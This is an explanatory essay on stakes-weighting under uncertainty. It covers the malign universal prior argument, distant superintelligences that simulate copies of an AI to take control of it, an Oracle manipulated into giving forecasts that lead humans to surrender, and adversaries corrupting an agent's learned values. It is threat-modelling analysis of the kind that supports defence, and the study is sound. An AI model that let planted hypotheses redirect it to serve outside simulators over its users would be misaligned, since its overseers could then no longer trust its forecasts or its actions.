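# Does weighting hypotheses by their stakes protect an agent from planted hypotheses?

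## What it means to weight a hypothesis by its stakes, and to plant one

Stakes-weighting is a way of deciding under uncertainty in which an agent gives a hypothesis more weight the more probable it is and the more the choice matters if it is true. It belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, or anything else that can deliberate and act) ought to choose given its beliefs and desires. The question here is how an agent that weights hypotheses this way fares against an adversary who tries to change what it does by changing which possibilities it takes seriously.

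Writers on the subject start from the same formula but reach opposite conclusions. Some hold that the weighting makes an agent hard to manipulate, because the agent's choice usually matters little in the possibilities that an adversary can make probable. Others think it makes the agent easy to manipulate, because anyone can claim that everything depends on what the agent does next.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

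An agent's credence in a hypothesis is how confident the agent is that the hypothesis is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident of something and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. If exactly one of several hypotheses must be true, the agent's credences in them add up to 1.

Utility is a number for how strongly the agent prefers an outcome, whatever the reason for the preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to measure it. Suppose someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then look for a lottery between those two cities that the person likes exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives Cardiff a 3/4 chance, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The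 zero and the unit are arbitrary, so we could instead set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. The relative sizes of the gaps stay the same, and the rest of the argument needs only those.

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. Under expected utility theory, an agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. A separate entry in the encyclopedia, with the same main title, covers expected utility itself and gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The last two columns below rearrange the numbers from that example.

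| Hypothesis | Credence | Utility of taking it | Utility of leaving it | Stakes (taking minus leaving) | Credence × stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.6 | 5 | 0 | +5 | +3 |
| It stays dry | 0.4 | 5 | 10 | −5 | −2 |

The expected utility is 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it, so the walker should take it. The last column adds up to the difference, +1.

### Why the weighting is not an extra rule

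The match holds in general. Write p(H) for the credence in hypothesis H and U(a,H) for the utility of act a if H is true. Then

EU(a) = Σ p(H) × U(a,H)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Subtracting the same expression for another act, b, gives

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ p(H) × [U(a,H) − U(b,H)]

The bracket is the stakes of H, with a plus sign if H favours a and a minus sign if it favours b. The agent should prefer a exactly when the sum is positive. So maximising expected utility requires weighting each hypothesis by its stakes.

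The derivation assumes that the agent's credence in H is the same whichever act it considers. This fails in puzzles where someone has predicted the agent's choice and arranged the world to fit the prediction. On some theories the choice is then evidence about the arrangement, and p(H) no longer factors out.

The encyclopedia's second version of the umbrella case shows that changing the stakes alone can change what the walker should do. The chance of rain is still 0.6 and the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but being dry with an umbrella is now worth 4, being wet 2, and being dry without one 8. Taking the umbrella therefore leaves the walker 2 better off if it rains and 4 worse off if it doesn't. Weighted by probability, that is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in favour of the umbrella and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 against it, so the walker should leave it at home.

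We can add a third hypothesis to the original numbers, that a friend will call off the walk. The umbrella then makes no difference, and both acts have a utility of, say, 7. The stakes are zero, so the hypothesis contributes zero at any credence. If its credence is 0.99, and rain and dry weather split the remaining 0.01 in the old ratio of three to two, the sum is 0.006 × 5 − 0.004 × 5 = 0.01. This is still positive, so the walker should still take the umbrella. The statistician Leonard Savage made ignoring such hypotheses an axiom, the Sure Thing Principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as permission to ignore any state of the world in which the two acts have the same result.

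But a zero-stakes hypothesis can still change the decision, because any credence it gains has to come from other hypotheses. Suppose the warning of rain came from the friend, and the walker begins to suspect that it was an excuse for cancelling. The credence in a cancelled walk rises to 0.4, and the credence in rain falls by the same amount, to 0.2. The sum becomes 0.2 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = −1, so the walker leaves the umbrella at home. The cancelled-walk hypothesis still adds nothing to the sum itself, but it has explained away the evidence for rain. A zero-stakes hypothesis therefore has "no influence however probable" only if it leaves the ratios among the other hypotheses unchanged.

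The same trade-off appears in ethics, where the hypotheses are moral theories. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe someone with 51% credence in a theory on which an act is slightly wrong and 49% in a theory on which the alternative is gravely wrong. They think it reckless to follow the first theory just because it is slightly more probable. They also point out that the rule "act on the theory you find most probable" depends on how one counts theories. If a 60% theory is divided into two near-identical theories at 30% each, a rival at 40% becomes the most probable, even though both 30% theories still recommend the same act. An adversary could exploit this just by splitting a theory into versions. Summing over hypotheses avoids the problem because the two 30% theories together count as much as the original 60% theory.

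Ross (2006) argued in *Rejecting ethical deflationism* that an agent can set aside a zero-stakes theory, on which no act is better than any other, for practical purposes, however probable the theory is. This works if the theory ranks all acts as equal. If it makes them incomparable instead, the difference in value between them is undefined, so it can't be multiplied by the credence and the sum is undefined too.

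### The two levers

A planted hypothesis is one whose credence or stakes an adversary has arranged in order to change what the agent does. The formula shows how much arranging the adversary has to do. Suppose that without interference the agent prefers a to b by a margin D in expected utility. The adversary plants a hypothesis with credence c, under which b is better than a by s, and the other hypotheses shrink in proportion to make room. The agent switches to b when

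c × s > (1 − c) × D

For the walker, D is 1, so a planted hypothesis with a credence of one half needs stakes greater than 1. At a credence of 0.99, it needs stakes above about 0.01, and at one in a million, it needs stakes of about a million.

The adversary can therefore raise p(H) or raise the stakes, and more of one can make up for less of the other. The hopeful argument about stakes-weighting concerns adversaries who can raise p(H) a great deal but the stakes only a little, and the worried argument concerns the reverse. Keeping either one low doesn't by itself protect the agent unless it is exactly zero. Trivial stakes can decide the matter when the credence is near 1, and so can a trivial credence when the stakes have no upper limit.

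An agent can use the same arithmetic when there is no adversary. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that at least ten times as much is at stake if the case for giving $3,200 to fight extreme poverty is sound as if it is not. They conclude that a credence of 0.1 in that case is enough to make giving the right choice. (By the inequality above, any credence over one in eleven is enough.) The stakes of a sincere moral argument can thus change what an agent does even when the agent remains fairly sure that the argument is wrong. A test that rejected every such case would reject much ordinary prudence.

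### Ways to plant a hypothesis

The easiest way to plant a hypothesis is to assert it. A message raises the agent's credence in a claim according to its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the message is if the claim is true than if it is false. With a prior credence of one in a million and a likelihood ratio of ten, the agent ends up at about one in a hundred thousand. That credence is still tiny, but the speaker also chooses what the claim is about and so can make the stakes as high as they like. In Pascal's mugging, for example, a stranger promises or threatens something so vast that its tiny probability seems not to matter.

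An adversary can also create situations that look like the agent's own. The philosopher Adam Elga gave the standard example in his 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil, in an impregnable base on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate's experiences are always indistinguishable from the original's, so he is reading the same message. If the duplicate acts to surrender within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

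Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now be as confident of being the duplicate as of being the original, since nothing in his experience tells the two apart. Copying him therefore sets his credence that he is the duplicate at one half, and the threat sets the stakes of that hypothesis. If the original would lose G in utility by surrendering and the duplicate would lose T by defying the threat, Dr. Evil should surrender when T is greater than G. With n duplicates under the same threat, Elga's principle makes the condition n × T > G, so the Force could make up for a mild threat by making more copies.

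Elga restricts the principle to people who exist in the same world. A person who merely imagines being a brain in a vat need not give that idea equal credence, so the Force must actually build the duplicate or convince the person that it has. Others, including Weatherson (2005) in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, reject the principle altogether. Weatherson objects that it treats uncertainty, where the agent has no definite probabilities, as if it were a risk with known odds, and that such principles tend to become incoherent in paradoxical cases. If that is right, making copies may still unsettle an agent's beliefs, but the adversary can't set a particular credence by choosing how many to make. In one version of the scheme, the simulation hypothesis, the agent's observations come from a computation that someone else runs. Thomas, in *Simulation expectation*, notes that our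 descendants could in principle simulate enormous numbers of twenty-first-century people using negligible resources.

An adversary might plant a hypothesis without sending the agent a message, by occupying a place favoured by the agent's prior, the credences it starts from before any evidence. The usual example is the universal prior, Solomonoff's assignment of probability to computer programs, in which a program's probability halves with each extra bit of length. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a short program might describe a whole universe whose inhabitants could try to influence what users of the prior predict. In a passage quoted in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, Christiano describes these inhabitants looking for places where someone relies on the prior for important decisions, and concentrating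 their efforts there. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* adds that they might simulate the viewpoints of important decision-makers and punish choices they dislike, which would raise both the hypothesis's probability and its stakes.

### Protecting beliefs and protecting choices

Elga separates what Dr. Evil ought to believe from how his beliefs and values together ought to guide his action. A large change in belief may not change what someone does, while a small one may. Suppose Dr. Evil wants the Earth destroyed and is indifferent to his own comfort, even to being tortured. The message takes him from certainty that he is Dr. Evil to a credence of one half that he is the duplicate, but he still fires because he has nothing to lose if he is the duplicate. A promise with a credence of one in a million and stakes of two million hardly affects the walker's beliefs but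 still changes what the walker does.

If a system only reports probabilities, any protection has to apply to its beliefs, because it makes no choices that stakes could affect. David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* gives the example of an honest oracle. Humanity asks it whether their president would look back with approval on a war with some aliens. By any normal calculation the answer is yes, but the oracle starts to consider whether it is in a simulation, and its forecast shifts. In the comments, one writer objects to relying on impacts instead of probabilities, because working out the impact of a choice still requires a prior over worlds, which is the source of the problem. Another replies that even if there were an objectively correct prior over worlds, an agent's probabilities about where it is would remain "hackable by simulations",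 whereas expected values are "not hackable in the same way".

Guarantees about an agent's beliefs don't automatically carry over to its choices. One commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a computable variant of Solomonoff's method whose prediction errors exceed those of any efficient rival program by no more than that program's length in bits. This in effect limits how often an adversary can fool the predictor, but not how much damage the adversary can do, since the errors may all fall on the few predictions that matter most. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers building importance into the predictor, so that it gives more weight to the possibility that it is a copy whose decisions influence a large part of the universe. But someone must first specify which parts of the universe are important.

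### Standards of protection

"Protection" can mean several things, and a defence may provide one without the others. Take the loss from an attack to be the expected utility that the agent gives up by acting differently, measured with the credences it would have had if the adversary had stayed away. A defence might then offer any of the following:

- Unchanged choice: the agent does what it would have done without the attack.
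- Bounded loss per attack: no single attack costs the agent more than some fixed amount.
- Bounded total loss: no series of attacks, however long, costs more than some fixed amount altogether.

An agent whose choices never change loses nothing, so it meets all three. But that is a demanding standard and perhaps an undesirable one, because an agent that no assertion could move would also ignore true warnings. A limit on each loss is easier to achieve but can provide very little protection. Decision theorists have a standard illustration of this, the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Someone with circular preferences trades A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small payment for A, and ends up where they began but slightly poorer. Each round costs only the small payment, but nothing stops the other party from repeating the trades. Similarly, an agent that never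 loses more than one unit to a planted hypothesis can lose a thousand units to a thousand of them.

The measure of loss, however, assumes that the agent's credences before the attack were the right ones, which is fair when the planted hypothesis is a lie. But in Elga's story the duplicate exists and the threat is real. If the reader of the message is the duplicate, surrender saves him from torture, even though it was a pure loss by his old credences.

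## Why the weighting disarms planted hypotheses with little at stake

Weighting hypotheses by their stakes works best against an adversary who can make a hypothesis very probable but can't make much depend on it. Paul Christiano described such an adversary in his 2016 argument about the universal prior. His argument depends on how that prior turns weights on programs into forecasts.

### The universal prior

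Since the universal prior halves a program's weight with each extra bit of length, a program of L bits has a weight of 2^−L. These weights also give a probability to every string of symbols, such as the readings from a sensor. The probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−L(p)

To predict what follows 0101, we compare M(01010) with M(01011). Suppose only two programs are short enough to matter, one of 10 bits that prints 01010 and one of 13 bits that prints 01011. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9.

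A program's running time does not affect its weight. A program that simulates billions of years of history before it prints anything gets the same weight as one of the same length that prints at once. The weight does depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to a program's length. That number can be large, so in practice there are many universal priors, one for each language.

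The method's main attraction is that someone who uses the universal prior will predict accurately after enough observations, provided that a computable process generates the data. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states this guarantee formally. But no computer can calculate the prior. Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this brings two of the defenders' replies into conflict. They answer the objection that the choice of language is arbitrary by saying that the priors for different languages converge as data accumulate, and when critics object that nobody can compute the prior, they point to computable approximations. But these approximations don't always converge, so relying on them weakens the reply about arbitrariness.

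### Reasoners inside the prior

Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict what a person will type next. Xu lists several kinds of program that could make this prediction. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then picks out the typing. The second may well be shorter, because the laws and starting conditions of a universe can be simpler to write down than the present state of a room. But it also needs an address for the typing within that universe, which may take many bits.

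Another possibility is a program that simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. There is an argument that such programs could control the forecast.

Some very short programs produce universes in which intelligent life evolves. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life as his model, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. He guesses that about 16 bytes would cover the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for which cell to read as output, and he considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. By comparison, he thinks the observations of anyone making an important decision with the universal prior would contain at least a million bytes of information.

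The inhabitants of a simple universe can work out that it is simple. They then know that programs which read some part of their universe carry a lot of weight in the universal prior, and that changing that part affects the forecasts of anyone who uses the prior. They may care about some of the decisions based on those forecasts. Xu's example is a user deciding which program to write and run next. By influencing that choice, the inhabitants could bring their own values, or even themselves, into the user's world.

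So they simulate the users. They pick a place in their universe that a short program would read, such as a cell near the starting pattern, and write a user's past observations there. At the important moment, they add whatever forecast will lead the user to act as they wish. Until then, the program containing their universe has predicted everything correctly, so the user has no evidence against it.

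The program also has to be short enough to compete with the ordinary one that simulates the user's universe. Its advantage is that its inhabitants can choose which users and decisions to target. They can ignore users whose version of the prior gives the inhabitants' universe a long description. Xu guesses that only between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, so concentrating on those multiplies the inhabitants' influence there by a million to a billion. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, which multiplies their influence by another thousand if one decision in a thousand is important.

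Both figures are guesses, and Xu says he isn't sure of the first. Their product is a factor of between 10^9 and 10^12, equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of program length. Whether that is enough depends on how many bits the ordinary program needs for its address, which nobody has calculated.

One natural objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then goes wrong must be longer than one that goes on predicting correctly. Xu replies that the change needs no extra code, because it results from a plan the simulated inhabitants make. Another objection is that different universes will push in different directions, so their influence should cancel out. He replies that one simple universe may outweigh all the others, because weight falls so fast with program length. Even a hundred equally influential universes could share the benefits if the inhabitants of each intervened with a probability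 of 1%. He treats the amount of computation needed to simulate the users as an open empirical question, though it might be a small burden in universes with plenty of computing power.

### Copies run by a distant superintelligence

An adversary can get much the same effect within a single universe. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* considers a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that runs many copies of an AI built on Earth. The AI on Earth can't tell whether it is the original or a copy. On Elga's principle, if there are n copies, it should have a credence of n/(n + 1) that it is a copy, or 0.999 for 999 copies. Elga restricts the principle to people in the same world, but it still applies here because the copies really exist.

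The superintelligence decides what happens to the copies, so it can change which facts about its surroundings the AI on Earth should consider most probable. A particular worry on Arbital is an AI that serves "the programmers" and identifies them as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. If that AI is probably a copy, the superintelligence is probably causing the keystrokes.

For the attack to work, the AI must reason about the causes of its experiences and have goals that such reasoning can redirect. It must also expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens in its region of space, and to choose as if their choices were linked to its predictions of them. The attacker might gain influence over that whole region by using some computing time. It would prefer to run no copies of the AI and have the AI merely believe in them. But a commenter on the page points out that an AI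 good enough at prediction would detect the bluff, and that copies of an early AI take little computation to run, so the attacker would probably run them. Rolf Nelson had already suggested using the same trick for a good purpose, with a friendly AI influencing an unfriendly one.

How high the credence would go is disputed. Another commenter on the page considers AIXI, an idealised agent that combines Solomonoff's method of prediction with the pursuit of reward. The commenter leaves open whether AIXI's credence in being simulated would be 50% or 99.999%, but argues that it could not come arbitrarily close to 1, because AIXI gives some weight to predictors that reject the simulation argument, and some of those are quite simple. As a rough illustration, if a predictor that ignores the copies is 20 bits longer than one that counts them, and both fit the evidence equally well, its weight is smaller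 by a factor of 2^20. The odds in favour of the simulation hypothesis then cannot exceed about a million to one, however many copies the attacker makes.

### The Oracle's mistake

In Matolcsi's 2024 story, aliens demand territory from humanity, and the humans consult an honest, superintelligent Oracle. They ask how likely their president is to approve in ten years if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. War looks better at first, because the humans would very probably win and the demands are unjust.

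Then the Oracle recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on simulations. It would be cheap to simulate an Oracle at a moment like this, with nothing else in the simulation except what the Oracle observes. For each real Oracle facing such a decision there could be millions of simulated ones, so this Oracle is probably simulated. (Bostrom's own conclusion is weaker. Thomas notes that his Simulation Argument of 2003 is not strictly an argument that we are in a simulation, and that Bostrom doesn't endorse the argument of that kind which others have drawn from it.)

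The Oracle then reasons that someone might run such simulations to influence real Oracles that reason this way. It estimates that human values are unusual among simulators and that the aliens' values are more common, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. They can make a simulated president disapprove after a war and approve after a surrender. The Oracle therefore forecasts that surrender is more likely to win the president's approval, and the humans hand over the territory.

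Some readers of the story doubted that the Oracle could know what its simulators want. One argued that being simulated is, by itself, equal evidence for almost every set of values, so the influences cancel. Matolcsi replied that a superintelligence with a lot of computing power should learn at least something about how the simulators' values are distributed. He also thinks all simulators would want humanity to hand power to an AI that would work out what the various simulators value and serve those values. If he is right, uncertainty about who the simulators are doesn't make the attack harmless.

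He thinks the humans made two mistakes in using the Oracle. The first was relying on an Oracle whose credences might differ from theirs. A farmer whose planet the aliens have taken protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in detail just to fool an Oracle. The Oracle says this would be a good point if the farmer existed outside the sentence it had just heard. But making the Oracle share the humans' credences would not solve the problem, because simulating all of humanity on one planet would still take few resources compared with what the simulators might gain.

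He thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for a probability at all. In base reality, large parts of the universe depend on where the border with the aliens runs. In a simulation run with few resources, the decision affects only the small segment the simulators provided. The humans should weight the probability of a good result by the importance of the decision, but the Oracle left the importance out.

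### What the weighting does to the simulation hypothesis

Suppose an agent is 99.9% confident that it is in a simulation where little depends on its choice. Say the stakes are 1 in the simulation and 1,000,000 in base reality, and the two hypotheses favour opposite acts.

| Hypothesis | Credence | Stakes | Credence × stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Base reality | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

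Base reality has about a thousand times as much influence on the choice as the simulation, even though the agent thinks it is a thousand times less likely. The agent therefore does what is best in base reality. If it is actually in the simulation, it loses one unit.

A commenter on Christiano's argument had already given the same defence in terms of "utility variance". The commenter argued that ordinary hypotheses will determine what an agent does, despite their lower probability, so long as utility varies much less between acts under the simulation hypotheses. With two acts, low variance is equivalent to low stakes, because if the acts' utilities differ by s, their variance is s²/4. But the sum uses the difference, not its square, so the variance exaggerates the contrast. In the table, the stakes differ by a factor of a million and the variances by a factor of a trillion.

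The adversary succeeds only when the odds in favour of the simulation exceed the ratio of the stakes. Here the odds must exceed a million to one, which is a credence above about 0.999999. On Elga's principle, the adversary would need more than a million copies for each original. The result is the same whether the agent thinks of itself as one individual who doesn't know where it is or as deciding for all the copies at once. In the second case it compares 999 copies at one unit each with one original at a million units, which gives the same ratio.

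The adversary may be able to run a million copies. The Oracle imagined millions of simulations for each real decision, which would be enough to reverse the result in the table. We therefore need a reason to think that the ratio of the stakes is larger than the number of copies. Matolcsi offers one when he remarks that whoever wins the real territory can run millions of simulations on those planets if they want to. On this view, base reality matters more because it contains the resources that any number of simulations would use.

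Let V be the value of what the original controls, n the number of copies, and v the value of what each copy controls. The simulation hypothesis gets more weight when n × v is greater than V. If value is proportional to resources, n × v can't exceed the value of everything the simulators put under the copies' control. An adversary who commits few resources can divide them among any number of copies, but the total stays the same. Making a million copies instead of a thousand raises the agent's credence that it is a copy and correspondingly lowers the stakes for each copy.

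The adversary could still win by putting more under the copies' control than the original has. Matolcsi accepts that a civilisation with a huge universe might run very large simulations, or reward the simulated people outside the simulation, but he expects base realities to be much bigger altogether. (A later section takes up simulators who offer large rewards.)

The defence also assumes that the simulation hypothesis lowers the agent's credence in each ordinary hypothesis by the same proportion. The Oracle's reasoning meets this condition, because the Oracle still expects the humans to win if the war is real. A hypothesis that also changed the Oracle's view of the real war could change the decision even with no stakes of its own, as the cancelled walk did for the walker with the umbrella.

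The argument also applies if the copies are real. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes hypothetical aliens who use physical planets as "zoos", with inhabitants much like us and hidden machines that alter what they observe at crucial moments. If there are enough zoos, most planets that look like Earth will be zoos, but a natural Earth will still have more influence over the universe than any single zoo. A comment on the post adds that an agent with the right utility function doesn't need a separate measure of importance, because maximising expected utility already weights hypotheses by their stakes. An agent that is still learning its utility function is harder to protect, as the next section discusses.

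The stakes depend on what the agent values. Matolcsi writes as a utilitarian who cares about the total amount of good in the world, so what happens to a galaxy matters much more to him than what happens in one simulated room. But if Elga's Dr. Evil cares about his own comfort, torture is just as bad for him whether he is the duplicate or the original on the moon. The duplicate's lack of power doesn't lower his stakes. Matolcsi admits he has no good answer for people who want to be selfish, and he suspects that the ordinary idea of selfishness may not be coherent once there are copies.

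He applies the argument to himself as well. People on Earth spend very little time thinking about simulations, but simulators may be especially interested in the moments when they do. So while writing his post, he thought he was likely in a small simulation that would end when he finished, and that there was a decent chance a message of thanks would appear in the sky. Yet he would have turned down a $100 bet that it would appear, because money is worthless to someone whose simulation is about to end. Money can still help people in a simulation of the whole Earth, and it is worth the most in base reality, where it could help protect humanity's future. He says he makes all his decisions, including bets, almost as if he were in base reality.

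He takes this to show that probabilities of this kind are a poor guide to action, a subject he returned to in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), the first in a series on where priors come from. But weighting by stakes still uses credences, so it would not have helped if the Oracle's credence in base reality had been zero, however high the stakes.

### Doubts about whether the attack exists

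Some critics think the adversaries in Christiano's argument couldn't carry out their plan. Because the adversaries live inside computer programs, they can't calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. They can only simulate people who use a workable approximation. Anyone who wants answers in a reasonable time will choose an approximation that favours fast programs, and a program that runs one universe until life evolves and then runs another inside it is extremely slow. According to these critics, the adversaries can affect the universal prior but can't work out which effects they want, and they can't affect the practical methods that they can understand.

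Self-reference creates a related problem. If the user's method considers the reasoners' own program, the reasoners have to simulate a world that contains a simulation of themselves. Their simulation always runs behind what it simulates, so by the time it shows them which part of their universe the user reads, they may have missed the chance to change that part.

Defenders of the argument reply that influencing a method takes less knowledge than running it. An expert competing to advise a minister can guess what advice the minister trusts without simulating the ministry. Matolcsi thinks the objection matters little anyway, because the simulators might live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. The Oracle doesn't have to compute the universal prior either, only make a reasonable guess about who might be simulating it. This answers the objection about computability, but it gives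 up the precise weights that made the original argument look like a result about a mathematical object.

Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument for a different reason. He thought that using the universal prior was good reasoning, so if it gave simulators serious weight, we should too. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why he changed his mind in 2025. Solomonoff's method treats the predictor as standing outside the world it predicts, with no built-in expectation that its data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet rather than from the inside of a star. The ordinary program therefore needs extra bits to specify the inhabited planet. The adversaries target only decision-makers, so their program does not need most of those bits. Wyeth compares this to arguing for God from the surprise of being conscious and not a rock.

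The computer engineer Wei Dai had put a similar case to him in terms of program length. Suppose two universes have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions, and a civilisation in one of them runs simulations of a planet in the other. A program that describes the real planet must contain the laws, the starting conditions and a pointer to the planet, and a program that describes a simulation of it needs the same laws but different starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation instead. The simulation technology adds nothing to the length, because it develops naturally when the program runs. The two descriptions are therefore about equally long, and a trillion simulations would together have about a trillion times the weight of the real planet.

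Evidence might not correct this. The simulators can end each simulation soon after they intervene and start a new one from the present state of the real planet, so the simulations' share of the weight need not fall each time an important moment passes and nobody intervenes. If Wei Dai is right, the stakes ratio of a million in the table would be far too small, because base reality would have to matter more than a trillion times as much as each simulation.

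Wyeth still has many reservations, and he guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. The adversaries' universe must be simple, and life must evolve there fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. Its inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and care about universes they have no contact with. They may also have to coordinate with adversaries in other universes. Even then, he doesn't expect their program to do drastically better than its rivals at the start. He also argues that moments simple enough to single out become rarer over time, so a predictor should eventually learn that nobody is intervening, though perhaps only after many years.

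Others rely on a limit to how often the universal prior can be wrong, which follows from the prior's definition. A predictor that assigns probability q to what actually happens loses log₂(1/q) bits. If the true program is L bits long, its initial weight is 2^−L, so the predictor's total loss can't be more than L bits. A predictor that is 99.9% confident in a false forecast gives the truth a probability of 0.001 and loses about 10 bits, so it can make at most about L/10 such mistakes. If we take Xu's figure of a million bytes as the length of the true program, L is 8 million and the limit is about 800,000 mistakes, but an adversary who cares about a single decision needs only one.

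In the discussion of Wyeth's post, a critic of this defence argued that a program containing agents with goals can predict correctly for any length of time and make its false forecast when that would serve the agents' goals. The critic added that such limits don't rule out false forecasts about acts that nobody is likely to choose, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why they would.

The guarantee also assumes that a computable process produces the data. A world that contains a user of the universal prior, and reacts to the user's forecasts, may not be computable, because the prior itself isn't. A forecast can also prevent the evidence that would have corrected it. When the Oracle predicts that the president will regret a war and the humans give in, the war never happens, so nobody finds out that the forecast was false.

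## Where that defence stops: predictors, learned values and simulators who pay

An agent that is 99.9% sure it is in a simulation can still act as if it were in base reality if it chooses by expected utility, knows what it values, cares about the world at large and has little at stake in the simulation. If any of these conditions fails, a planted simulation hypothesis can change what the agent does.

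### Systems that only report probabilities

A predictor can't apply the weighting itself, and the people who use its forecasts may not be able to apply it afterwards. Suppose the Oracle advising on the alien war is 99.9% confident that it is in a simulation whose president will certainly disapprove of a war and approve of a surrender. In base reality, it thinks, the president would approve of a war with probability 0.95 and of a surrender with probability 0.10. Its forecasts average the two cases:

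Approval after war: 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095

Approval after surrender: 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.9991

Anyone who acts on these figures will surrender. But suppose a decision the president approves of is worth one unit in the simulation and a million in base reality. The simulation then contributes 0.999 units in favour of surrender, and base reality contributes 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 0.85 = 850 units in favour of war, so the humans should fight.

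The humans can't work this out from the forecasts. If the Oracle had thought surrender better in base reality too, with the 0.95 and the 0.10 swapped, it would have reported 0.0001 and 0.99995. Both pairs round to 0% and 100%. The humans would have to ask for a separate forecast under each hypothesis, which means telling the Oracle what counts as a simulation.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, interviewed by Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, disagrees with people who hope that an AI built only to forecast would be safer than one that pursues goals. She expects simulators to choose whichever false forecast leads the AI's users to do something irreversible, so the users will discover the error too late.

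Kosoy traces the simulators' advantage to what she calls bridge rules. An ordinary hypothesis needs the laws of physics and also long, messy rules for translating those laws into what a camera sees. Simulators avoid most of that length by writing the camera's readings somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of electrons. If this saves 100 bits, the simulation hypothesis gains a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, in prior probability. An agent that weights by stakes would still favour the simulation hypothesis unless base reality mattered about 10^30 times as much as the simulation.

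Two commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about whether a better decision theory could protect an agent whose predictions are already compromised. One thought the problem might lie more in how agents decide than in what they believe, because an agent that would never do what simulators want gives them no reason to simulate it. The other replied that any decision theory needs a model of the situation, and the simulators have corrupted that model. Planted hypotheses would seem to the agent like ordinary beliefs about the world, and its world model might simply predict that most available acts lead to a utility of −10^10.

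The second commenter's example shows that stakes-weighting lets an agent discount a low-stakes simulation only if its world model lists the simulation as a separate hypothesis, with its own credence and utilities. If the model gives only one predicted utility for each act, the agent has no separate hypotheses to reweight.

### Agents that are still learning what to value

Stakes are differences in utility, so an agent can't calculate them without a utility function. Some AI designs use inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system infers a utility function by watching people, assuming that what they do reveals what they want.

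In a discussion of Christiano's argument, one commenter accepted that an agent with known values can behave as if it were outside the simulation, but argued that an adversary would instead attack the agent's inference about which values to serve. Suppose a distant superintelligence called Mu simulates many copies of the agent and tries to convince it that the people it is watching are "mumans", who look human but want what Mu wants. If the agent believes this, it will adopt Mu's values as the ones it was built to serve.

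Another commenter objected that Mu can tamper only with the copies it runs. If every copy behaves as if it were outside the simulation, the simulated ones will learn the wrong values, but the real one will watch real humans and learn the right ones. Mu would have no influence over an agent that ignored simulation hypotheses.

The reply was that how to specify which hypotheses to leave out is unclear. The objector accepted this and said they hadn't considered that the designers would need a formal definition. Another participant agreed that a better decision theory fixes some of the possible problems, but thought every credible proposal for recovering a utility function still relies on something like the universal prior.

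The order of the agent's calculations also matters. Suppose the agent is 99.9% confident that it is watching mumans. If it settles on the most probable values before weighting hypotheses by their stakes, it will adopt Mu's values. Weighting by stakes then makes matters worse, because base reality probably matters most by Mu's standards too, and the agent will concentrate on doing what Mu wants there.

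The agent could instead keep each set of values attached to the hypothesis that supports it, so that it serves human values if the people are real and Mu's values if they are mumans. With the stakes from the earlier example, the agent would then act to serve human values in base reality. But it needs a common scale for comparing the two sets of values. If Mu can invent values by which even a small simulation matters enormously, the agent could still end up acting on the simulation hypothesis. People who are unsure which moral theory is right have a similar problem, although the theories they compare usually weren't designed by an adversary.

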